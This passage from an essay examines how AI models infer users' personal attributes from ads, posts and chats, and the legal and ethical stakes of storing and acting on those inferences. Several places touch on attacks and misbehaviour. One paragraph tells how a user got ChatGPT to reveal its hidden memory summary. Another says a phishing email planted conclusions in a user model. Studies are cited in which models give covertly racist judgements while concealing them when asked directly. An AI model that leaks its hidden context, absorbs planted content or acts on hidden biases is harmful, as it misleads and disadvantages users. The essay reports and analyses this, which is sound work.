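Combining sessions doubled the accuracy of the age guesses, which were then off by less than one bracket on average. It made little difference for party preference and none for income, presumably because the advertisements revealed little about either. For party preference, Gemini was only slightly more accurate than someone who always answered "Labor" would have been. Chen and colleagues present this result as a success because it far exceeds a baseline built from national figures, but that baseline scored only 3 percent because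 it always chose the conservative Coalition, which hardly any of these volunteers supported.

Facebook's software had selected the advertisements partly according to its own predictions about each user, so Gemini's inferences drew on those predictions as well as on the user's habits. People have less control over which advertisements they see than over what they post. Chen and colleagues warn that an ad blocker or coupon finder with permission to read web pages could quietly collect the advertisements shown to everyone who installs it.

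Six people also guessed from 100 of the single sessions. They did better than Gemini 2.0 Flash on gender (74 percent against 60) and worse on age (22 percent against 30). They weren't asked to read two years of one person's advertisements, so we don't know whether a patient person could have combined the sessions as well as the model did.

### Combining or searching

A long history may also help a profiler because it is more likely to contain a few very revealing posts. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that can help distinguish this from true aggregation, which combines clues from many posts. The program uses GPT-4o to turn a user's posts into a network of jobs, places, habits and relationships, and links each item to its source post. When it infers an attribute, it cites the items it relied on, so a reader can trace the conclusion to particular posts.

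Khan and colleagues tested the network method on 208 real Reddit users with about 450 comments each, after filtering out comments that stated the user's age or sex. It got sex right for 88 percent of them and age for 81 percent, counting an age range as correct if it contained the true age. On invented users with eight attributes each, it was right 87 percent of the time. Among the Reddit users whom every method could handle, giving GPT-4o the whole history was 95 percent correct, compared with 85 percent for the network method, so the network was not the source of the accuracy.

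For a typical inference, the model cited only about 3 percent of a user's comments, or roughly 14 out of 450. Given only the cited comments, GPT-4o could still infer the attribute 52 percent of the time, compared with 7.5 percent when given the same number of random comments. Much of the work therefore seems to be finding the right comments, and a person who came across the same 14 could probably have interpreted many of them.

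Khan and colleagues then took 30 users the program had been right about, deleted the comments it had cited and ran it again. It was still right 73 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent when they deleted the same number of random comments. The remaining comments evidently contained substitutes for many of the missing clues. A user who found and deleted her 14 most revealing comments would be somewhat safer, but the program might still infer her age.

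If a person with enough time could do much the same, what protects most users from aggregation is practical obscurity.

### The mosaic theory

American courts have had to decide whether it can be an invasion of privacy for the police to combine observations that would each be harmless alone. The view that it can is called the mosaic theory, because a single tile doesn't show the picture. The government had earlier used the same idea to keep documents secret, arguing that a foreign spy could piece together something dangerous from papers that looked trivial.

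In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the GPS case that prompted Bankston and Soltani's cost test, the police had tracked Antoine Jones's car for 28 days. The appeals court held that the month of tracking was a search, even though anyone may watch a car on a public road. It reasoned that no passer-by sees all of a man's journeys, and that someone who does can infer whether he is a regular churchgoer, a heavy drinker or an unfaithful husband. The Supreme Court also ruled for Jones, but the majority's reason was that the police had physically attached a device to the car. Five justices wrote or joined separate opinions suggesting that long-term tracking could itself invade privacy. One of them, Samuel Alito, thought that four weeks was surely too long, but did not say where the limit was.

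In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the police had obtained 127 days of phone-company records, with 12,898 location points, for a man they suspected of a series of robberies. The government argued that the records were too imprecise to reveal much. Chief Justice John Roberts answered that the police could deduce the man's movements by combining the records with other information, and that relying on inference did not make this any less of a search. He added that phone companies hold such records about nearly everyone, so the police don't need to know in advance whom they want to follow. The Court held that the police need a warrant for seven days of records, and left open whether they need one for fewer.

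The legal scholar Orin Kerr had already set out the main objection in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012). Courts had traditionally considered separately whether each step in an investigation was a search. To judge the steps together, they need to know how many amount to a search, and they have no principle for deciding. They also have to decide which steps belong together, for example when two agencies each watch a suspect for three days, or when the police collect records but never analyse them. The seven days in *Carpenter* came from one of the court orders in the case, which was for seven days of phone company records, so the rule might have been different if the order had been for a different period.

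The line is hard to draw because, as the table of gambling clues shows, no single clue turns an innocent remark into a revelation. But ten clues are still very different from one, and the law often sets a threshold where no natural one exists. Congress, for example, applied Title VII to employers with fifteen or more employees. Kerr's question about which steps belong together is harder to answer, because a language model can combine records that different people collected years apart for unrelated purposes, and it isn't obvious who assembled the mosaic or when.

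Kerr's preferred step-by-step approach resembles Mainz's claim that innocent steps from an innocent start can't end in a wrong. A judge who accepts the mosaic theory rejects that claim, at least for the police. The theory is a weaker argument against a private firm, because the Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, and someone could consistently hold the police to a stricter standard than everyone else.

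### Anthropic and the Department of War

The police in *Carpenter* demanded records from phone companies, but agencies can also buy location data from data brokers. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for data it bought. Bang and Gallagher report in *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI's role in mass surveillance* that the Defense Department and other agencies have bought data from brokers, who get some of it from advertising marketplaces.

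In 2026 the use of such data became part of a public dispute between Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The Department wanted a contract that let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but insisted on keeping two, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

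In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), pointed out that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. He argued that AI can assemble this "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a full picture of anyone's life. He accepted that some of this surveillance may be legal, but only because the law had not caught up. Anthropic also believed that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user had intended, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

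The same order reproduces a post in which Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, demanded "full, unrestricted access" for every lawful purpose and accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, denied any interest in watching Americans, telling Pirate Wires that the Department was not the FBI and that mass surveillance was "not our business". According to beSpacific's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, he also argued that existing law and policy already forbid it, so the contract needed no further restriction.

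Both sides could therefore say they opposed mass surveillance while disagreeing about whether the term covers the analysis of purchased records. Michael came close to confirming that this was the issue when he complained on a podcast that Anthropic didn't want the Department to "bulk collect public information on people" with its system. The remark is quoted in The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance*, a partisan source. The Decoder, summarising reporting by the New York Times, describes permission to process commercial location and browsing data as a core issue on the day the talks collapsed. So the surveillance half of the dispute seems to have been largely about combining data that the government could lawfully obtain. The other half concerned weapons, and in his post Hegseth treats both as a question of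 who gets to decide.

The Department responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, which led to two lawsuits under different statutes. In August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation in the other case by two votes to one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Both cases are about how the government may treat a supplier that refuses its terms, and neither settles whether the government needs a warrant to combine records it has bought.

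The Department's position on data has the same form as the objection. It holds that if an analyst may buy and read each record, a model may read them all. Its stronger argument is that elected governments, rather than suppliers, should set the limits on lawful surveillance. That could be true even if Amodei is right about aggregation, and Congress would then be the one to act. His warning about purchased records doesn't depend on Claude noticing what an analyst would miss. Analysts could assemble the same records by hand, but only for the few people they had reason to investigate.

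## What changes when inferences are stored and reused

If the dinner guest who noticed the host's missing wedding ring writes "separated?" in a notebook, the guess can outlast his memory of the evening, though writing it down doesn't make it more reliable. Ten years later, someone who has never met the host can pick up the notebook and read the entry, copy it, search for other troubled marriages, or show it to the host's landlord.

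People kept notebooks like this long before language models. In the 1960s, American credit bureaus sent investigators to ask neighbours about a person's drinking, housekeeping and love life, and sold the answers to insurers and employers. Congress responded in 1970 with the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which lets people find out what a bureau holds on them and dispute it, and requires bureaus to leave most negative information out of their reports after about seven years. The Act didn't restrict what the neighbours themselves could think. Congress evidently thought a stored opinion needed rules that a passing one didn't, even though people had formed both.

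Storage also removes a difficulty in applying contextual integrity, a framework for judging flows of information. The stranger who scrolled on passed no information to anyone, so there was no flow to judge. Once a firm has stored "lives in Melbourne" in a database, someone can send that entry elsewhere, and we can ask on what terms they may do so.

### How a message becomes a profile

In an example from *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026), a woman, here called Alice, asks an assistant to help her write to her manager asking for sick leave. She mentions that she woke up with a fever again and can still send a client handoff that night.

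The software first extracts facts that Alice has stated, such as the fever and the promised handoff, and links each one to the message it came from. Monteiro and colleagues call facts like these "memory" and reserve the word "inference" for the conclusions the software then draws from them. For example, it infers that Alice may feel pressure to keep working while ill, with a confidence score of 78 percent, and that she may have an ongoing health problem, though she said neither of these things.

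The software shows ChatGPT users what a model could conclude from their own chats, but it doesn't reveal how ChatGPT itself works. It adapts the general user model, a design from *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) meant to give other programs background knowledge about a person. That paper's system captures the user's screen as she types and clicks, and one model transcribes what it shows. A second model turns the transcript into plain-English statements about her, each with an explanation, a link to the evidence and a confidence score from 1 to 10. When a new statement arrives, the system searches for older ones on the same subject, and the model revises them to account for it. Other programs can then search the statements, so if the user types "help me with this section", a chatbot can look up what she has been writing.

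The rewriting step can make a guess look better supported than it is. In one illustration, the system has stored that the user periodically looks at ice cream recipes while writing, and then adds that he sent some recipes to a colleague during a meeting, each with a confidence of 6. The model merges these into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes" and raises the confidence to 10. Sending a recipe to a colleague isn't the same as being distracted by it, but a program that looks up the merged statement finds only a claim marked as certain.

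In tests, the system's confidence scores were more often too low than too high. Eighteen people each gave the system their last 200 emails and judged ten of its statements. They rated 76 percent of the statements accurate, including every one with the highest confidence. Shaikh and colleagues had sampled statements from across the range of confidence, so the accuracy of the whole store could be higher or lower.

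Storage matters because programs use old conclusions as premises for new ones. Suppose 76 percent of stored statements are right, and a conclusion drawn from one is right 76 percent of the time when the statement is right and never otherwise. Only about 58 percent of these conclusions will be right (0.76 × 0.76). People also build on their own guesses, and often forget that they were guesses. The general user model at least keeps the evidence, so someone could check it.

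Some of the evidence may have nothing to do with the user. One participant found that the system had drawn fairly confident conclusions about their interests from a phishing email. Shaikh and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit this weakness. People can also plant false beliefs about someone through gossip, but they have to persuade another person.

The system keeps old statements but gives them less weight in searches. The model gives each statement a decay score, and searches multiply the statement's relevance by e^(−2 × decay score × age in days). With a decay score of 0.1, a week-old statement keeps about a quarter of its original weight. With a score of 0.6, it keeps almost none. A program can also search with the decay switched off, whereas a landlord can't choose to remember a caller from three years ago as clearly as if she had rung this morning. Even when later evidence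 reduces a statement's confidence to zero, the system keeps it "for transparency", although ordinary searches don't return it.

Shaikh and colleagues tried to limit what the system takes in. They designed it so that users could eventually run it entirely on their own devices, and users can edit or delete any statement. A filter also checks each observation before the system processes it, using criteria from contextual integrity, such as who the subject is and who will receive the information. Participants still flagged seven of the 180 statements as breaches of their privacy preferences. To predict what a user would want left out, the filter uses what the system has already inferred about her, much as the villager had to guess a woman's religion before he knew what else he could guess.

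### Which items users can see

According to Monteiro and colleagues, the memory pages of the leading current assistants let people read and delete stored memories, but users rarely see what a model has inferred or could infer about them. Alice might find "asked for help with a sick-leave note" on such a page without learning whether a model had inferred that she was chronically ill.

In April 2025 OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory, which had been a list of saved items that users could read and delete one by one, to include information gathered from their past chats. The following month Willison, who later profiled Hacker News users, asked ChatGPT to dress his dog in a pelican costume. ChatGPT added a background sign for Half Moon Bay, near where he lives. He then got it to print the hidden text it received at the start of each chat, which included a summary of him that did not appear in the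 list of saved items. The summary contained judgements about what kinds of answer he preferred, each with a confidence label.

Willison had presumably mentioned his location himself, so the sign shows information moving from one conversation to another rather than an inference. The judgements about his preferences were inferences, and he could read them only because he knew how to ask.

### Conclusions that the model never states

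*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) treats inferring something and remembering it as separate states of information, each with its own questions about retention. A model can state a conclusion that nobody keeps, as when GPT-4 answers "Melbourne", the user closes the window, and the service deletes the conversation. This is like a remark at the dinner table, except that recording the remark would take effort, whereas chat services usually save conversations unless the user chooses otherwise.

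Other conclusions may exist only in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers look for them with probes, small programs trained to predict something, such as the user's gender, from the activations alone.

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a display that showed users a language model's apparent estimate of their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status as they chatted. The display used probes on the model, a version of Llama 2. The researchers trained the probes on conversations in which language models played users with known attributes, and the probes were right 94 to 98 percent of the time on other conversations of the same kind. When 19 real people tried the display, its estimates of their age, gender and education were right 78 percent of the time after six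 turns of conversation. Averaged over all turns, the estimates were right more often for men (70 percent) than for women (59 percent).

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) disputes what the accuracy of such probes can show. He trained a simple classifier on the same invented conversations without a language model, using only short sequences of words and letters.

| Attribute | Classifier using wording alone | Probe inside the model |
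|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 92% | 94% |
| Education | 97% | 96% |
| Socioeconomic status | 96% | 97% |

The differences are within the margin of error. The models playing the users made each attribute so plain in the conversation that a probe could have recovered it from anything that preserved the wording. A letter from a ten-year-old can also reveal the writer's age, even though a letter can't infer anything. Garg concludes that the published accuracies neither establish nor rule out that the model forms an estimate of its user.

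Changing the activations and observing how the answers change provides better evidence. Chen and colleagues asked the model about transport to Hawaii, and it suggested direct and connecting flights. When they shifted the activations towards low socioeconomic status, it answered that there were no direct flights. They tested 30 questions for each attribute. With their better set of probes, another model correctly matched answers to kinds of user at least 93 percent of the time. Garg's comparison doesn't undermine this result, but shifting the activations might have introduced the general idea of cheapness rather than changed an estimate of the person asking.

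An informal experiment in 2026 tested which features of a message change the probes' predictions. The experimenter took 48 neutral messages to a small Llama model and changed one feature at a time, such as spelling, grammar or an emoji, to make 520 pairs. Adding an emoji changed the predicted gender in 15 percent of cases, always from male to female. More complex grammar tended to raise the estimate of education, while typing errors sometimes lowered it. British spelling made almost no difference. Three other models showed very similar patterns.

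The probe gave a neutral message a 94 percent probability of coming from a man. "As a dad of three" raised this to 99.6 percent, while "as a mum of three" lowered it only to 50 percent. The two phrases shifted the estimate by equal amounts in opposite directions when measured in log-odds, where 0 means an even chance. The neutral message scored 2.75, the dad's 5.5 and the mum's 0. The mum's phrase was strong evidence, but the starting estimate favoured men so heavily that the phrase only brought it to an even chance.

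These pairs don't resolve Garg's objection, because a classifier that reads only wording would also change its prediction when the wording changed. In a more relevant example, a user asked how to stay calm during turbulence on a long flight. With an emoji in the message, the probe's reading changed from male to female and the answer focused more on anxiety and reassurance. When the experimenter kept the emoji but pushed the activations back towards "male", that emphasis disappeared. This is only one message, but it suggests that an estimate of the user's gender, which nobody had asked for and the model never stated, was affecting the answer.

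Users can't reliably discover such estimates by asking. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) also used probes to look for users' age, gender, race and socioeconomic status. It found that two models sometimes didn't mention a user's age even when their answers showed they had retained it.

If nobody reads or keeps an estimate like this, it doesn't persist as a record does. The activations are temporary, although a service may hold them for a while to save computation. While they last, the estimate resembles a person's private impression of someone, which can make him more soothing or more brusque without his mentioning it. This case fairly supports the objection that humans infer personal attributes too. The display that Chen and colleagues built even makes the model's estimate easier to examine than a landlord's private impression.

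However, the conversation itself usually persists. A model that rereads it can form the same estimate again, and a better model may form new ones. A person who forgets what a friend said can no longer draw conclusions from it, but a service that keeps Alice's messages can still draw a conclusion about her health next year, even if it never wrote one down.

### The law on inferred facts

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal information that is processed automatically, and otherwise only information that is in an organised file or intended for one. It doesn't apply to a landlord who only draws a conclusion from a caller's accent, but it does apply once he types that conclusion into a spreadsheet of applicants. A model's estimate is probably covered even if it is never stored, because automated processing doesn't have to leave a record, though it is hard to see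 what a company could give a user who asked to see an activation that no longer exists.

The Regulation gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, such as health and sexual orientation. In 2022, in case C-184/20, the EU Court of Justice considered whether this protection covers facts that nobody has stated. A Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests, including their partners' names, and the authorities published the declarations online. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran reports that the Court recognised that a partner's name, though not sensitive in itself, could reveal sexual orientation through "an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction". Pinsent Masons adds that the Court held that publishing such names was an unjustified interference with privacy.

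Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* takes the ruling to cover any personal data "liable indirectly to reveal" sensitive information, so the protection applies before anyone draws the inference. In a 2024 case about a pharmacy, the Court added that an order for medicine can be health data even when the medicine is only probably for the customer. A conclusion about Alice's health is therefore unlikely to be exempt just because its confidence score is below 100 percent.

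A drawback of a broad rule like this is that a firm that believes AI can infer "everything from everything" would have to treat all its data as special. Courts therefore need some way to distinguish facts that support the deduction, such as a partner's name, from those that usually don't, such as the colours in a photograph.

California's privacy statute explicitly counts inferences as personal information when a business uses them "to create a profile about a consumer", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Attorney General Issues Opinion Interpreting "Inferences" Under CCPA* (2022). In *Opinion No. 20-303*, Bonta and Lee (2022) told a member of the state assembly that people could demand to see inferences that a business had generated itself. Reed Smith's *CCPA's "right to know" includes inferences drawn from personal information* notes that this holds wherever the business got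 the underlying information, but that the business need not reveal its trade secrets. Some passing inferences aren't covered because they aren't used to build a profile, such as when a shop deduces a customer's full ZIP code to deliver a parcel.

A right to see an inference doesn't ensure that the inference is well founded. In 2019 the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a "right to reasonable inferences" to fill this gap. It would cover inferences that invade privacy or damage reputations, and hard-to-verify inferences that organisations use for important decisions. Before using one, an organisation would have to explain why its data was an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference was relevant to its purpose, and how it knew its methods were reliable. The person concerned could then challenge the inference.

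An insurer that wanted to use the conclusion about Alice's health would have to justify drawing it from a sick-leave email, even if she really was ill. A "reasonable" standard is open to the old objection that legislators can't clearly define which inferences are permissible. Wachter and Mittelstadt partly avoid this objection by making the organisation state its reasons, instead of asking legislators to list good and bad inferences in advance, but somebody would still have to decide which reasons were good enough.

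The GDPR contains no such right, and the European Commission's proposed amendments of November 2025 would not have created one. A leaked draft would have limited the special categories to data that reveals a sensitive fact directly, which would have undone much of C-184/20, but the Commission dropped that change before publication. The published version proposed that information should not count as personal data for an organisation that has no reasonable means of identifying the person. This could have put some profiles of pseudonymous users outside the GDPR, at least while held by a firm that couldn't identify those users. The proposal would also have made it easier for organisations to refuse access requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. It needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

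### Correcting the record

Storage can also be used to defend model inference. A landlord's or colleague's hidden opinion can follow someone for years, and they have no way to dispute it. A stored inference can be better because they can read, correct or delete it. Credit-reporting law shows that this advantage exists in practice.

This depends on Alice knowing where to look. She can open her assistant's settings, but the users of a forum may never learn which firms have profiled them. Even with access, she may find too much to check. If an assistant stored five inferences a day, it would have 1,825 after a year, and spending ten seconds on each would take her about five hours. At the 76 percent accuracy that Shaikh and colleagues measured, about 440 would be wrong.

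Correction also doesn't help someone who objects to a true inference. If Alice does have a chronic illness, she has no error to report. She may want the assistant to delete the conclusion or keep it from advertisers, and some participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study wanted such restrictions. When an inference is false, correcting it can mean disclosing the truth. A man whom a shop has wrongly classed as rich would have to tell it that he is poor.

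People who have the right to see an inference about them may not have the right to have it deleted. California's statute lets people demand deletion of information that a business collected *from* them, which arguably excludes conclusions the business reached itself. They can also ask the business to correct inaccurate information. In Europe, people can ask for both correction and deletion, within limits, but a probability is hard to correct. If a profile gives a 78 percent chance that Alice feels pressure to work while ill, and she doesn't, the figure may still have been a fair estimate from her messages.

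Deleting a conclusion may not remove it for good either, if the messages behind it remain. Khan and colleagues' program could usually still infer a user's age or sex after the user had deleted the comments it cited. An assistant could infer the conclusion about Alice's health again the next time it read her old chats, unless it kept a note not to do so, and that note would have to mention her health.

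A mistaken inference is even harder to correct once it has been copied. The GDPR requires an organisation that corrects or erases personal data to tell everyone it sent the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A program that looked up someone's profile may have kept only what it concluded from the profile, without recording where the conclusion came from. Gossip spreads in much the same way, and nobody can take it back, but a company that logs every lookup of a profile can at least find out who received the mistake.

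## What changes when inferences trigger actions automatically

The dinner guest who is also his host's landlord can conclude that she has separated from her husband and still renew her lease. Premise 2, that people's inferences are mostly permissible, is plausible largely because people can infer something without acting on it. Software often acts on its inferences automatically. A program can guess that a shopper is short of money and change the offer on her screen in the same second, without anyone at the company learning what it guessed.

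### When nobody reads the result

Some people think a system without a human reader is better for privacy. In December 2005, days after the *New York Times* revealed that the National Security Agency was tapping Americans' calls without warrants, the federal judge Richard Posner wrote in the *Washington Post* that machines cannot invade privacy merely by collecting and processing data, since "a computer is not a sentient being". He thought sifting by computer protected people because it kept most of their messages away from intelligence officers. Google defended Gmail on similar grounds. Until 2017 its software scanned people's email to choose advertisements, and the company stressed that no human read the messages.

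The argument is right about one kind of harm, which is exposure to other people. If Nagel is correct that exposure hurts even when nobody disapproves, a patient is harmed less when a program sorts her test results than when a receptionist who knows her family does. Unlike the program, the receptionist could also think less of her or mention the results to other parents at school.

Posner's argument covers only the discomfort of unwanted observation, but people also care about what happens to them afterwards. *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm* (2011), by the legal scholar Ryan Calo, separates that discomfort from the harm of having information about you used against you. A government that keeps a man off a plane because of what a program found in his data has harmed him in the second way, even if no official ever looked at the data.

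Suppose a landlord in Woodside stopped answering his phone and installed software that told callers with certain accents that he had no vacancies. Nobody would form a belief about any caller's race, but those callers would still be turned away.

A defender could answer that this is discrimination rather than an invasion of privacy. Mainz would say that the wrong lies in the use, as he did about Facebook. That is a reasonable way to classify it, but the objection was supposed to reassure people about models that infer things. When the inference and the use happen in a single step, it would hardly reassure the caller to learn that only the use had wronged her.

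In Posner's own example, too, a human officer eventually looks at the people the program flags, most of whom will be innocent, as in the search for gamblers.

### Guessing who is a child

ChatGPT already acts on guesses about its users. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced that software would estimate whether an account on ChatGPT's consumer plans belongs to someone under 18. The software bases its estimate on how long the account has existed, what times of day the user is active, how she uses ChatGPT over time and what age she has given. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics she talks about.

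If the software estimates that a user is a minor, ChatGPT restricts several kinds of content, including graphic violence, sexual or violent role play and material that promotes extreme dieting. Since August it has also automatically moved such users into a separate version, described in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The estimate can override the date of birth the user entered at sign-up. It can also change later, so an adult may be moved to the teen version after months in the ordinary one.

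People make similar guesses, and this is generally accepted. A barman who thinks a customer looks young asks for identification, and she shows a card and puts it back in her wallet. When ChatGPT predicts that a user is young, she gets an email and a prompt. She can then prove her age through an outside company, Persona, with a live selfie, a government ID or, in some countries, both. OpenAI says Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an estimated age. It also says ChatGPT stops predicting a user's age once she has verified it.

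The barman, however, judges by a face that the customer has chosen to show him, while ChatGPT guesses from a user's topics and the hours when she uses it. To correct a wrong guess, she has to hand over a picture of her face or her passport. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*, adults whom the software had taken for teenagers complained that this requirement invaded their privacy. Users can email OpenAI to object. Those who don't want ChatGPT to estimate their age can verify their age in advance, but OpenAI doesn't offer verification on every account.

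OpenAI gives no error rates in these documents. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the system at times took roughly 12 percent of minors for adults. ChatGPT has about 100 million users under 18 each week, so that would be about 12 million minors. Judging the software also requires knowing how often it takes adults for minors, because a program that put everybody in the teen version would never miss a child. OpenAI says it chooses the safer version when it is unsure, which means accepting more mistakes about adults to make fewer about children.

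That seems a fair trade if the teen version works, since a misjudged adult loses some role play and sees no advertisements. But it is less clear that it works. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) describes tests by Common Sense Media, the children's media organisation he works with. The teen version is supposed to alert a parent when a child may be in serious danger. A tester posing as a 13-year-old, on an account linked to a parent's, wrote for 15 minutes about cutting herself. On another account, a tester wrote for half an hour and mentioned needing a plan to end her life. The parent received no alert in either case, or in other conversations that lasted an hour.

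In those failures, the software didn't act on signs of distress that almost any adult reading along would have noticed. Guessing the user's age wasn't the problem, because the account already belonged to a supposed child. Posner counted the absence of a human reader as a protection, but a child in danger may need a human to read what she writes.

### Advertisements chosen from conversations

Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram. The change took effect that December in most regions. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking might see hiking groups and advertisements for boots. The company said it would not use conversations about topics including health, religion, politics and sexual orientation to choose advertisements. Users could adjust their advertising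 preferences, but at launch the only way to keep their chats out of the system entirely was not to use the assistant.

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements beneath ChatGPT's answers in the United States, for people on the free plan and the cheapest paid one. It planned to match the advertisements to the current conversation and not to show them near discussions of health, mental health or politics. Users could switch off personalisation, and advertisers would not see the conversations.

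The inference about boots is trivial, and most users would probably have volunteered it. But harmless topics can also lead to sensitive conclusions. A woman who asks for looser dresses, then a bigger car, then a job with better leave has not discussed her health, but a shop assistant who heard all three requests might guess that she was pregnant. A rule that excludes conversations about health doesn't obviously exclude this guess, and neither company explained in its announcement how its software would treat it.

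OpenAI's promise about advertisers resembles Google's defence of Gmail. It gives the user some protection, but less once she clicks on an advertisement. If an advertiser asks to reach people who seem to be planning a divorce, and she follows the link and gives her name, the advertiser can work out why she saw the advertisement. The Australian study of Facebook advertisements showed that even the choice of which advertisements to display carries information about the viewer.

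### Answers adapted to a guessed user

A chatbot can also act on a guess by changing its answer. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) tested one form of this by giving ChatGPT the same request from users with different names. In one example, a user asked for simple projects for "ECE", and ChatGPT suggested projects for early childhood education when the user had a woman's name and for electrical and computer engineering when the user had a man's name.

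The researchers studied real conversations without reading them by having a language model compare the answers and report only general patterns. Posner would have approved of this use of machine reading. They found no overall difference in quality between names, and a harmful stereotype in fewer than 1 percent of the differences that names caused. The ratings from the model they used as a judge matched those of human raters over 90 percent of the time for gender, but less often for race.

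If a woman wants engineering projects and ChatGPT suggests something else, she will notice the mistake and correct it in one sentence. She is worse off if the answer is only a little less ambitious than the one ChatGPT would have given a man, because she never sees that other answer.

A name gives some evidence of gender, but *DAIQ* ("Demographic Attribute Inference from Questions"; Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tested what models do with almost no evidence. The researchers gave 18 models 212 questions with no obvious clue about who wrote them, such as "What should I know before going on a cruise?" They asked the models for the writer's gender, race, wealth, education and type of home area, with two options for each. The models could also decline to answer, which the researchers counted as the only correct response.

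GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 guessed almost every time, while GPT-5 almost never did. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B rarely guessed race or gender but guessed education in over 95 percent of cases. The guesses mostly described an educated, well-off city dweller, usually white and more often male than female. One response gave the reason that people who take cruises have money to spare.

Panda and colleagues asked the models to guess, so these figures measure how readily a model speculates on request, not how often it does so unasked. The rates fell sharply when the instructions encouraged models to abstain. Panda and colleagues also assume that people would decline to guess, but they had no people answer the questions. A travel agent, for example, might well make the unremarkable guess that someone asking about cruises isn't poor.

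It matters more whether such guesses affect ordinary answers. For three models, Panda and colleagues compared the normal answer to each question with one written for a man and one written for a woman. They report that the normal answer was slightly closer to the version for whichever gender the model had guessed. The differences were small, and the distances are puzzlingly large. For GPT-4.1 Mini's male guesses, they averaged 0.93 and 0.96, but two answers to the same question would normally be much closer together on the usual scale. If the figures are similarities instead, the result is reversed, and the normal answer was closer to the version for the other gender. The reported result fits the earlier example of the nervous flyer's emoji, but neither is strong evidence.

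### Dialect and decisions

Adapted answers matter more when somebody uses a model to judge people. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested twelve models, the newest being GPT-4. They showed each model tweets in African American Vernacular English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and in Standard American English, and asked about the writer without mentioning race. In part of the study, the two tweets in each pair had the same meaning.

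Hofmann and colleagues compared the models' associations with African American English to surveys that had asked Americans since 1933 which adjectives they associated with African Americans. The models' associations were more negative than those in any of the surveys. When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive descriptions. Developers had trained both models on human feedback, which seems to have reduced negative statements about race without changing the models' associations with the dialect.

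The models matched speakers of the dialect with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and less often with psychologist, professor and economist. In imaginary murder cases, they chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in the dialect. Spelling mistakes and other regional dialects, such as Appalachian English, did not explain the stereotypes.

The results have largely held up on newer models. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about matched texts. On average, the models judged the writer of a self-introduction hireable 31 percentage points less often when it was written in African American Vernacular English, and all 19 showed a gap in that direction. They also judged the tone professional 77 points less often, but that is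 weaker evidence of prejudice, since many speakers of the dialect would themselves avoid it in a job application.

Törnberg also tested names and found the opposite. All 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, by 3 points on average, and people with Arab names by nearly 8. He suggests developers have trained models hardest against the form of bias that is easiest to check. An auditor who only swapped names on application forms would conclude that the models favoured minorities. His dialect test used just 15 self-introductions, written to include particular features of the dialect, so the size of the gap could differ for real applicants.

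How an employer asks the question can also matter. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gap between the dialects grew when a model saw both tweets together, as it might when ranking candidates. It grew further when the researchers named the dialects, which doesn't fit Hofmann and colleagues' finding that models express less prejudice when race is explicit. A model may treat the name of a dialect differently from the name of a race. The side-by-side effect was inconsistent across versions of Meta's Llama.

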